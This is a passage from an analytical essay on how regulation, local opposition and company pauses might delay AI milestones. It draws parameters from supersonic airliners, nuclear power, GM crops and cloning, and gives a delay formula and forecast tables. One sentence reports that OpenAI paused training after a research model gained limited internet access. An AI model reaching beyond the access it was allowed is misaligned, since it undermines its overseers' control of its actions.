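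Suppose a Concorde made 1,200 such flights a year with 65 of its 100 seats taken, and each passenger paid $100 more than on a 747. The extra fares would bring in $7.8 million. After paying for the extra fuel, the airline would have $6.1 million left at the old fuel price but only $1.1 million at the new one. That money would have to cover an aircraft that cost tens of millions of dollars and needed more maintenance. Even the $100 is optimistic, because Concorde would have saved about two and a half hours, so passengers would have been paying $40 for each hour saved when the average American worker earned less than $5 an hour.

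This supports the view that economics alone would have ended the programme. Boeing had originally planned to have its aircraft in service by the end of 1974, but its first wing design was too heavy and complex, and the delay meant that airlines would have had to commit themselves after the oil price rise. Concorde's makers kept their funding and still sold aircraft only to the British and French state airlines. Later, in 2001, Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and so would have been legal everywhere. Airlines preferred lower operating costs, and Boeing dropped it the next year in favour of a slower, more efficient aircraft. (The Sonic Cruiser offered a much smaller gain in speed than Concorde, so its failure is only modest evidence about supersonic flight.)

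In *Make America Boom Again*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) argue that the supersonic industry failed to develop because of the ban, and that better materials, engines and simulation now make a cheaper and quieter aircraft possible. On this view, Concorde's fuel use shows only what engineers could do in the 1960s. Subsonic airliners became far more efficient over the following decades because manufacturers could sell each new generation in large numbers, and supersonic designers never had that market. The argument is plausible, but it can't show that a second generation of supersonic airliners would have been good enough. Supersonic flight creates extra drag however large the market is, and subsonic aircraft would have kept improving too.

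### The attributable share

Supersonic flight stayed legal over the oceans, so sales for those routes offer a rough check on what happened without a ban. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft* that American restrictions on sonic booms would limit a more advanced supersonic airliner to long routes over water, where there might be a market for 300 to 500. If the FAA's potential market of 1,200 assumed unrestricted flight over land, the ban removed 700 to 900 aircraft, or 59–76% of the 1,186 that never entered service.

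But airlines took only 14 aircraft for ocean routes, or 3–5% of the market of 300 to 500. If cost and fuel had cut sales by the same proportion over land, a market of 1,200 would have yielded only 34 to 56 aircraft. The ban would then account for 20 to 42 aircraft, or 2–4% of the shortfall. As with nuclear power, the share attributed to restraint depends heavily on which cause the modeller counts first.

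Congress's vote adds little to the lower estimate. If orders for the American aircraft had become purchases at the same rate as Concorde's, where 74 orders led to 14 purchases, airlines would have bought 23. The vote and the ban together would then explain about 5% of the shortfall. Even 23 may be too many, since no American airline was state-owned, unlike Concorde's buyers.

The lower estimate attributes none of the poor sales for overwater routes to restraint. That is too strict, because a larger total market would have spread development costs over more aircraft, and because New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until 1977. The higher estimate is more flawed, because it makes the very implausible assumption that airlines would have bought 700 to 900 supersonic aircraft for overland routes at 1970s fuel prices. The true figure is probably much closer to the lower estimate for the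 aircraft of the 1970s, and more uncertain for the designs that might have followed.

### Repeal

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban within 180 days and to issue final noise standards within 24 months (Federal Register's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025)). The FAA missed the first deadline. It published a proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August (Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026)). The ban remains in force until a final rule takes effect. The House also passed a repeal bill in March 2026 (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls' *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026)), and a Senate committee has since sent its own version to the floor (AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate*).

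The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the pressure at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a fourteenth of the weakest boom planned for Oklahoma City. A pilot can stay within this limit through *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, which bends a descending shock wave back upwards. If the aircraft is high enough and only slightly supersonic, the boom never reaches the surface. Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew its small XB-1 demonstrator faster than sound on 28 January 2025 (AIAA's *Trump Orders FAA to Repeal Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* (2025)). The company demonstrated Mach cutoff two weeks later.

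The technique gives up much of the advantage of supersonic flight. At Mach 1.2, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would be about 1.3 hours shorter than on an ordinary jet, roughly half of what Concorde could have saved. Flying faster over land would require an aircraft shaped to make a softer boom. NASA built the X-59 to test such a shape. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026) and reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet within days (Ryan, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, 2026). After further testing, NASA plans to fly it over American communities to learn how residents react, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City.

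The proposed rule would still prohibit soft booms above the 0.11 limit, and the FAA does not expect an international standard for them before 2031. Airliners also need noise limits for take-off and landing. The FAA planned to propose those later in 2026, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026). The agency does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification based on the first rule alone.

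### Restarting after half a century

When Congress ended the programme in 1971, Boeing and its partners laid off 7,500 people. Nixon had warned that their "vital skills and experience" might be lost. An engineer who was 30 then is now 85. Some of the knowledge survived in air forces, which kept flying supersonic fighters, and at NASA, which studied a new airliner throughout the 1990s. In 2003, NASA showed that reshaping an aircraft could reduce its boom by about a third. But a fighter usually flies supersonically for minutes, while an airliner's engines have to sustain that speed for hours a day at a cost that passengers will pay.

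According to the FAA, two manufacturers are now developing supersonic passenger aircraft. Neither Boeing nor Airbus, the firms with the most experience building airliners, has announced one. Boom Supersonic has had to develop its own engine since Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022. The company started in 2014 and hopes to have its Overture airliner in service around 2029, 15 years later. Concorde took a little over 13 years from the Anglo-French agreement to the first scheduled flight. The comparison is loose because Boom has better computers and far less public money than Concorde's developers had, but it suggests that a company restarting today has to repeat most of the development work.

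For a modeller, the ban's effect therefore continues after its repeal. If the FAA issues its final rule in 2027 and Overture arrives on time, supersonic overland service will start at least two years after the ban ends. If no company had begun work during the ban, the gap would be more like 13 to 15 years.

### The five measures

The figures for depth and attributable share use the same 1960s forecasts, so a modeller who chose a more realistic baseline would have to change both.

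| Measure | Supersonic airliners | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 1971–73, three to five years before Concorde entered service | Congress's vote; the FAA's rule |
| Depth | 93–99% of aircraft; nearly 100% of civil supersonic flights over US land | 14 Concordes against forecasts of 200 and 1,200; four special authorisations |
| Breadth | 58–75% of the potential market | Aircraft for overland routes, as a share of the FAA's 1,200 |
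| Duration | 53 years so far, plus the time needed to restart | 1973 until now |
| Attributable share | About 5–75%, probably near the low end for 1970s aircraft | Counting economics first; counting the land ban first |

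## How far opposition and government action have slowed AI so far

Local opposition to data centres is the best-documented restraint on AI so far. People who live near a planned data centre put up with the nuisance of a project that mostly benefits others. Their opposition appears to have stopped many projects but to be delaying only a small amount of computing power.

### Projects stopped

Heatmap Pro, an intelligence platform, has the longest series of counts of data center projects cancelled after local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives the totals as two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also counts delayed projects. Its figures appear in its own *Q1 2026* (2026), The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion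 in projects in record first quarter* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports the latest count, from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct.

| Period | Compiler | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | At least 25 | 4.7 GW |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion |
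| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae uses a narrower definition, so the drop from 75 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition collapsed. Relae's own count rose to 16 from seven in the same quarter of 2025. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

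None of these totals measures lost computing power, since a developer who fails in one county can apply in another. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. But a group that monitors opposition will tend to notice contested projects first, so this share isn't a failure rate for the whole industry.

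### Moratoria

American communities passed more than 300 bans or moratoria on data centres between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). A Scripps News report published by ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), put the figure at nearly 500 in October. Some of these communities had no data centre to stop. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, adopted a moratorium through 2031 although no developer had proposed a project there (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Such bans inflate the count of moratoria, but they may also deter applications, an effect that trackers would not record.

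Two states have gone further. In July, New York paused new large data centres for up to a year, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The order applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Large electricity users seeking grid connections in the state totalled over 12 GW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), though not all of them are data centres.

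Texas followed in August, when Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals until regulators had audited every data centre that wanted to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The August order could delay about 300 large projects but left out many others, according to KERA News (2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

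### Size against total construction

SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, checked the local moratoria project by project. About 21 GW of planned capacity lies in areas with a moratorium, but the firm expects only three projects, with about 2.3 GW, to be late. It expects the other projects to avoid delay because the moratorium does not apply to their site or permit, or does not conflict with their construction schedule. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares the 2.3 GW with the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027, which makes the delayed share 6%.

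In a compute-based model, that 6% reduces the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 6% shortfall in new chips amounts to a delay of about 25 days, or less if developers install the chips elsewhere. However, the 2.3 GW excludes the Texas pause on environmental permits, which may be the most important measure.

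Meanwhile, construction is at a record. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 GW under construction and forecast more than 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027. They report that 40 campuses totaling more than 24 GW are already at an advanced stage, in response to one prominent investor's guess that only about 25 GW would be built. Companies would use more capacity if they could get it, since only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.

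Larger estimates of delay usually combine opposition with other causes. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the 16 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 would open late or never. Sightline blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as community opposition, so a modeller can't count the whole figure as restraint. SemiAnalysis disputes the popular claim that half of 2026 capacity is late, but accepts that some sites are, including one for Oracle that has slipped to 2029.

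### Polls and the November elections

Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre near their home, according to a 2026 Gallup poll, but someone can hold that view and still want faster AI. Gallup asked more directly about speed in spring 2025, and 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That poll is old by now, and Gallup didn't ask how much delay people would accept.

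Voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres by 4 November 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports these figures from Ballotpedia. They show how strong opposition is in places where a dispute has reached the ballot, which are unlikely to be typical.

The elections for Congress are harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses, but the newsletter Transformer judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In September, Data Center Watch had also found limited evidence that the issue consistently determines who wins. Some leading House Democrats now want a national moratorium on new data centres, but President Trump, who has called the opposition a "China PR thing", could veto one.

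### Government orders

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. In October, Lawfare described both events and called the result a de facto licensing system.

Both measures restricted deployment, so in an economic takeoff model they reduce revenue for a few weeks. They affect development directly only if the company's own researchers also lose access to the AI model. Investors' expectations may matter more, because investors who fear that the government could withdraw any new AI model may fund fewer chips. The planner in GATE also funds fewer chips when it doubts that automation will be extensive.

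The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. If the controls caused this whole fivefold gap, they would have set Chinese developers back by five months, assuming effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or eight months, assuming it grows tenfold. The controls probably caused only part of the gap, because American companies also spend far more on chips.

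Export controls are an unusual kind of restraint because the government that imposes them wants its own developers to go faster. They hardly change when the leading country reaches a milestone. In a model with two rivals, such as Gan's, they lengthen the follower's catch-up time by reducing its compute.

There is little delay to measure in Europe yet. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December, Reuters reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Restricting sales would reduce revenue, but whether the Commission could also regulate what companies do before release is disputed, because the law exempts research.

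### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both pauses were deliberate, but they were more like an airline grounding its aircraft after a near miss than the slowdown that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had in mind.

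The two pauses together delayed OpenAI by at most 25 days, and probably less, since the first covered only part of its training and chips kept arriving during both. The date when the first company reaches a given milestone may not have moved, because OpenAI's competitors carried on.

### Days lost and a year of progress

| Restraint | Size so far | Model input |
|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria | 2.3 GW, or about 25 days in 2027 | Growth of compute |
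| Texas and New York pauses | Unknown; about 300 large projects in Texas | Growth of compute, mainly from 2028 |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | Revenue; research productivity if staff lost access |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Revenue |
| OpenAI's pauses | At most 25 days | One company's research share |
| Chip export controls | At most five to eight months, for China | Catch-up time |
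| EU enforcement | None measured | Revenue |

The rows can't be added up, because they apply to different companies and countries. Individually, most are small compared with a year's progress. In 25 days, effective compute grows by 17% if it rises tenfold a year, and by 31% if it rises fiftyfold. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models gained about 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, they gain about one point in 25 days, and only about two even if the pace has since doubled.

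### The case that restraint has been negligible

Opposition and government action have not obviously slowed AI progress so far. Google DeepMind said in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and METR thinks Anthropic has been progressing about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in the same year that communities passed most of their moratoria on data centres. Opponents of data centres are also restricting computing power, which may matter less than it used to if Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

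Fast progress doesn't prove that restraint had no effect, since progress might have been faster without it. SemiAnalysis's audit is stronger evidence because it compares each moratorium with the project it was supposed to stop. Based on the audit, a forecast for 2027 that left out local moratoria would be wrong by weeks.

### The case that past delay understates future delay

A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a refusal in 2026 reduces capacity in 2028 or later. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) make this point in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, although the audit by their own firm, SemiAnalysis, found little delay. About three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. They forecast that 62.2 GW would be added nationally in 2028, and construction of most of it hadn't started. They call a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the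 biggest single risk to American data centre construction. Nuclear power had the same lag. The industry would have looked healthy in 1980 to anyone counting newly opened reactors, although construction starts had peaked years earlier.

Opposition is also growing quickly. If the delayed share of new capacity doubles each year from 6% in 2027, while the supply of chips would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the delay rises from 25 days in 2027 to about seven weeks in 2028, three and a half months in 2029 and almost nine months in 2030. A forecaster who held the 2027 figure constant would expect 25 days every year. The doubling is an arbitrary assumption, but Heatmap Pro's count of cancellations more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025.

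It is less clear that opposition grows with *capability*. Residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, which depend on how much companies build. Developers can address some of those complaints with money, and New York intends to make developers contribute to grid upgrades. Its moratorium is meant to give officials time to write rules under which building can resume. OpenAI's September pause and the government's order to Anthropic fit the argument better, since both concerned the most capable models. A modeller could therefore tie local opposition to gigawatts under construction, and tie government orders and company pauses to capability.

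Growing restraint may still come too late to delay the next milestone. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, companies will have built it with data centres that are mostly under construction now. A shortage of new sites in 2028 could lengthen the takeoff but not delay its start.

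## Turning the historical cases into model parameters

Restraint on AI has a short record, so forecasters estimating how long it could last have to look at older technologies. Nuclear power, GM crops, human cloning and supersonic airliners provide rough values for most of the parameters a model needs, but not for the probability that restraint happens at all, which is often the most important one.

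### The four cases side by side

| Measure | Civil nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Human reproductive cloning | Supersonic airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 10–20 years after the first full-scale American plant | 1–3 years after the first crops arrived | 16 years before the first usable embryo | 3–5 years before Concorde entered service |
| Depth | 50–93% | 99% of planting | 100% of births | 93–99% of aircraft |
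| Breadth | 35–82% of expected capacity | About 4% of the potential GM area | About 70 countries by law, all in practice | 58–75% of the potential market |
| Duration so far | 30 to more than 50 years | More than 27 years | 29 years | 53 years |
| Attributable share | 10–50% | 10–100%; 36% at Spain's adoption rate | Near zero to 70% of the delay | 5–75%, probably near the low end |
| Closest equivalent in a model | A slower input | A delay in adoption | A ban | A ban on the most valuable use |

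Tighter rules made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, much as a law that raised the price of compute would slow AI progress in a compute-based model. European governments kept GM seed out of the fields but couldn't stop companies from improving it elsewhere. Restrictions on cloning come closest to an outright ban on development. The American rule on supersonic flight closed the largest market, which gave manufacturers less reason to develop supersonic aircraft.

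Multiplying depth by the attributable share gives the cut that restraint caused, provided both use the same baseline. For American nuclear power, this is 8–44% of the capacity in the Atomic Energy Commission's low forecast. For GM maize, it is about 36% of the area that American adoption rates would imply, and for supersonic airliners, it is 5–74% of the FAA's potential market. Cloning has no such figure because its attributable share measures years of delay.

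Most of this restraint limited the use of technologies, and only in some countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that American nuclear generation has hardly changed in two decades, while China's has grown by almost 800% from a very low base. Brazilian farmers plant GM crops, air forces fly supersonic jets, and laboratories clone monkeys.

Knowledge could therefore grow elsewhere, but it didn't always. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically doesn't move abroad. He notes that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that without the Three Mile Island accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors, and its patents on obtaining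 energy from radioactive sources would be worth about $3 billion more. They compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries, so both figures are too high if American orders were already collapsing for other reasons, as the earlier cancellations suggest.

One possible explanation, from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is that products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, so blocking deployment also blocks the learning that would have lowered costs. AI Impacts is very unsure how far this applies to AI, because a company might be able to build a dangerous system with little deployment.

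A modeller should therefore measure breadth by both the size of the market and where the leading developers work. A European ban on AI would cover many customers but few leading developers, while an American ban would cover most of the leading developers.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose that progress runs at full speed until restraint begins, continues at a reduced speed while restraint lasts, and then returns to full speed. Write *T₀* for the date on which the milestone would arrive at full speed, *S* for the date on which restraint begins, *v* for the reduced speed as a fraction of full speed, and *D* for the number of years that restraint lasts. If *S* is later than *T₀*, restraint comes too late to matter. Otherwise the milestone arrives at

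*T* = *T₀* + min[(1 − *v*) × *D*, (1/*v* − 1) × (*T₀* − *S*)],

where "min" means the smaller of the two terms. The first term applies if restraint ends before the milestone arrives. The second applies if the milestone arrives while restraint is still in force. When *v* is zero, nothing can arrive during restraint and the delay is simply *D*.

We can check the formula with the earlier example of a law that halves growth from the start of 2029. The milestone was due at the start of 2031, so *T₀* − *S* is two years and *v* is 0.5. If the law is permanent, the second term gives a delay of two years, to the start of 2033. If the law lasts three years, the first term is smaller and gives a delay of 18 months, to mid-2032.

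The start date *S* is uncertain. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that restraint begins within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*). Uncertainty about the duration *D* can be modeled the same way. If restraint has a 10% chance per year of ending, it lasts ten years on average.

Limited breadth caps the delay. If developers outside the restraint could reach the milestone one year after *T₀*, the delay can't exceed one year, however strict the law is for everyone else. A modeller forecasting AI in only one country can ignore this cap, but most timeline models forecast when the milestone is first reached anywhere.

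The speed *v* is the hardest parameter to take from history, because the historical data count reactors and hectares, while a model needs the pace of research. One rough conversion uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If a government cut research compute by 44%, the high estimate of how much restraint reduced American nuclear capacity, research would run at 75% of full speed. A milestone three years away at full speed would then arrive one year late, even if the restraint lasted for decades. With a cut of 8%, the low estimate, it would arrive about six weeks late.

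Delaying a nearby milestone by ten years therefore requires a much more drastic measure than regulating nuclear power. Everyone who could reach the milestone has to stop, or nearly stop, for about a decade. Of the four cases, only cloning looks like this, and restraint may have caused almost none of the delay in cloning.

### A rare long delay and a likely short one

Suppose, for illustration, that a full-speed forecast gives a milestone a 25% chance by the start of 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2035. These numbers are somewhat lower than Halstead's forecast for Automated Coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which reaches 80% by January 2035.

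Plan A gives its own proposal a range that includes a 15% chance of a ten-year delay. If that chance is added to the forecast, the milestone can arrive by 2030 only if there is no delay, so the probability of reaching it by then falls from 50% to 42.5% (0.85 × 50%). The new median is the date by which the full-speed forecast reaches 58.8% (50%/0.85). Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2035 figures puts that date in late 2031.

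A 75% chance of a two-year delay also averages one and a half years. The chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is now 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 25%, or about 31%, because in three quarters of futures the world in 2030 is only where it would have been in 2028 without the delay. The table also assumes that the milestone can't arrive before 2027 and, at full speed, has a 90% chance of arriving by 2045.

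| | Full speed | 15% chance of a ten-year delay | 75% chance of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2028 | 25% | 21% | 6% |
| Chance by 2030 | 50% | 42.5% | 31% |
| Chance by 2035 | 75% | 64% | 67.5% |
| Date with a 25% chance | Start of 2028 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Median | Start of 2030 | Late 2031 | Late 2031 |
| Date with a 75% chance | Start of 2035 | Early 2039 | Late 2036 |

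The two medians are identical, so publishing only the median would hide the difference. The rare long delay barely changes the early dates but moves the 75% date by about four years, while the likely short delay moves all three dates by just under two years. The short delay matters most to someone preparing for an early arrival, because it reduces the chance of arrival by 2028 from 25% to 6%.

Both calculations give every future the same chance of restraint, which is reasonable if capability triggers restraint. If restraint instead has a constant hazard, it is more likely to begin before a late milestone than before an early one. At a hazard of 5.4% a year, the chance that restraint begins before 2030 is still 15%, but the chance that it begins before the milestone is only 5% if the milestone is due in 2028 and 35% if it is due in 2035. With a ten-year halt, the chance that the milestone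 arrives by 2030 is 47%, and the median moves only to autumn 2030.

### What starts restraint and keeps it going

AI Impacts bases its general findings on three cases that Heninger investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The findings suggest what could raise or lower a hazard rate, but they don't give a value for it.

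Social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially where regulators enforced them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers with Covid would have lost its standing in medicine and paid fines. Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts doubts that a research taboo could work for AI now, because so many people have already built careers in it.

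Accidents may prompt restraint, but they are hard to use in a forecast. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but the accident could have changed opinion or just given people who already objected a memorable example. The public response is also hard to steer, since many people took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to demand safer reactors.

Once a regulator is in charge, restraint tends to last. AI Impacts points out that people blame a regulator for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Heninger adds in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that the coalition behind a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the banned industry has lost money and influence. Both arguments support a large *D*. But some restraint ends quickly or weakens. In 1974 the US National Academy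 of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and a conference replaced it with strict guidelines the next year.

In that essay, Heninger mainly asks whether a technology catches up after a pause. The formula assumes that it doesn't, whereas in Gan's model a twelve-month pause delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months, because compute accumulates during the pause. Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, an interruption from outside the technology, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, and major gains resumed only in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines, which had improved in the meantime. Even then, the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

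He suggests that a ban drives investors and skilled staff out of a field and shrinks the market for the input that was supposed to accumulate. These are good reasons to doubt a full rebound. But the evidence is weaker than the number of graphs implies, because few technologies have been completely banned and then had the ban completely repealed. Demand for AI chips might also stay strong if a law stopped new training but let customers keep using existing models.

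### The missing failures

The table includes only cases in which something held the technology back. These cases can show how deep restraint went and how long it lasted, but not how often people try to restrain a technology and fail. The success rate is 50% if the four came from eight serious attempts, but 5% if they came from eighty.

In the example above, a 5% chance of a ten-year delay moves the median from the start of 2030 to the middle of that year. A 40% chance, Alexander's estimate for a well-designed pause by the United States and China, moves it to 2037.

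Larger collections of cases have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have gained from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Its case list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains the three investigated cases and eleven plausible but uninvestigated ones, including airships, fracking and recreational drugs. The selection rule suits a project about how people resist strong incentives, but it excludes every case in which they gave in.

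Heninger concedes that most technologies never face a ban or crushing regulation, but argues that most are also much less frightening than AI. He says that frightening technologies, such as weapons of mass destruction and some medical research, often do face restrictions, which sometimes work. Narrowing the comparison this way is sensible, but it creates another selection problem. Nuclear power may seem frightening today partly because campaigners succeeded, while people have forgotten how frightening some accepted technologies once seemed.

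The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman draws the opposite conclusion from a different comparison group. He argues that *general-purpose technologies*, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions, always spread in the end. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI activism* summarises Suleyman's examples. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the outside world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually adopted what they had resisted.

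Harrison answers that a 300-year delay is hardly a failure for someone who wants a ten-year pause. Harrison also thinks general-purpose technologies are a poor comparison for restraint, because individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier ones, while a handful of very large companies build the leading AI models. The first reply is stronger, at least for a timeline model, because the length of the delay matters there even if the technology is eventually adopted. But the restraint in Suleyman's examples was also very limited in breadth. For example, printing spread across Europe while the Ottomans did without it.

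A proper denominator would include every technology that met organised opposition, whether or not the opposition succeeded. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for civilian technologies. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) come closer for weapons, because they examine failed attempts at arms control as well as successful ones. They conclude that success depends on whether a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value and whether political and social conditions make control feasible.

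Nuclear weapons programmes are a rare case in which restraint can be counted. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay reports that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most. About ten countries have the weapons now, so roughly 70% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That is an impressive record for individual countries, but nuclear weapons still exist. Timeline models forecast when a technology first arrives, and preventing that arrival requires every capable developer to hold back. If five developers each had a 70% chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all five would do so is about 17%. An agreement could raise that figure by making their decisions depend on each other.

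Maas points out that abandoned projects leave few records, but progress also often stops without any restraint. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 measures, such as tractor efficiency and bridge length, and finds 18 plateaus lasting 21 years on average. Regulation is only one of six explanations it offers, alongside physical limits, changing prices and wartime shifts in research. A two-decade plateau is therefore weak evidence that anyone restrained the technology.

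Selection also affects estimates of duration, because a list of restraints now in force is more likely to include long ones than short ones. If restraints last eight years on average and are equally likely to end in any year, those in force on a random date will last 16 years on average from start to finish. Heninger says that most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. A modeller should treat that as evidence about unusually durable restraints, even though some may still have decades to run.

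Harrison's estimates of how much protest contributed to particular decisions don't solve the problem either. The estimated effect is 30–50 percentage points for Europe's halt on GM crops and 10–30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. Harrison based these judgments on a few hours' research per case, and restraint occurred in all the cases.

### How AI differs from the four cases

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that the comparison can supply useful concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals even though the technologies differ. It can, but borrowing a number is harder to justify, because a duration of 50 years carries over only if whatever sustained restraint for that long also applies to AI.

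One reason to expect weaker restraint on AI is that developers can charge for much of what they create. Many benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, go to the public, and no company can charge for them. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Maas also finds that restraint was easier when a technology's development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies, however, sell each generation of models while they build the next.

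However, companies with a lot to gain have lost political fights before. Harrison notes that Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its reactors offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed it the next year. Heninger, writing in 2023, adds that politicians can't tell AI companies' promises from the hype around other technologies. His point is much weaker now that Anthropic's annualised revenue has, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, grown tenfold a year for several years.

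Military value is a more serious difference. None of the four restrained uses would have given a country much advantage in a war. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that AI could greatly increase a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so heavily. Harrison's counterexamples are Sweden, which could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally renounced them in 1968, and Kazakhstan, which had given up its inherited arsenal by 1995. But both countries renounced weapons that the superpowers kept, and the Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Military value may therefore limit breadth more than it limits the number of countries willing to hold back.

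AI is also useful in far more kinds of work than a reactor or an airliner, so voters could lose more from restraint. A commenter on Katja Grace's post *We can prevent progress* argued that none of her examples of slowed technologies combines all of AI's difficulties: risks with little political salience and no scientific consensus, massive economic costs from restraint, and a need for fast global coordination. Another commenter replied that forgoing future gains is easier than giving up something people already use, and that nobody proposes to take away today's models. Disputes over data centres show that political salience can also change, though they mostly concern local harms.

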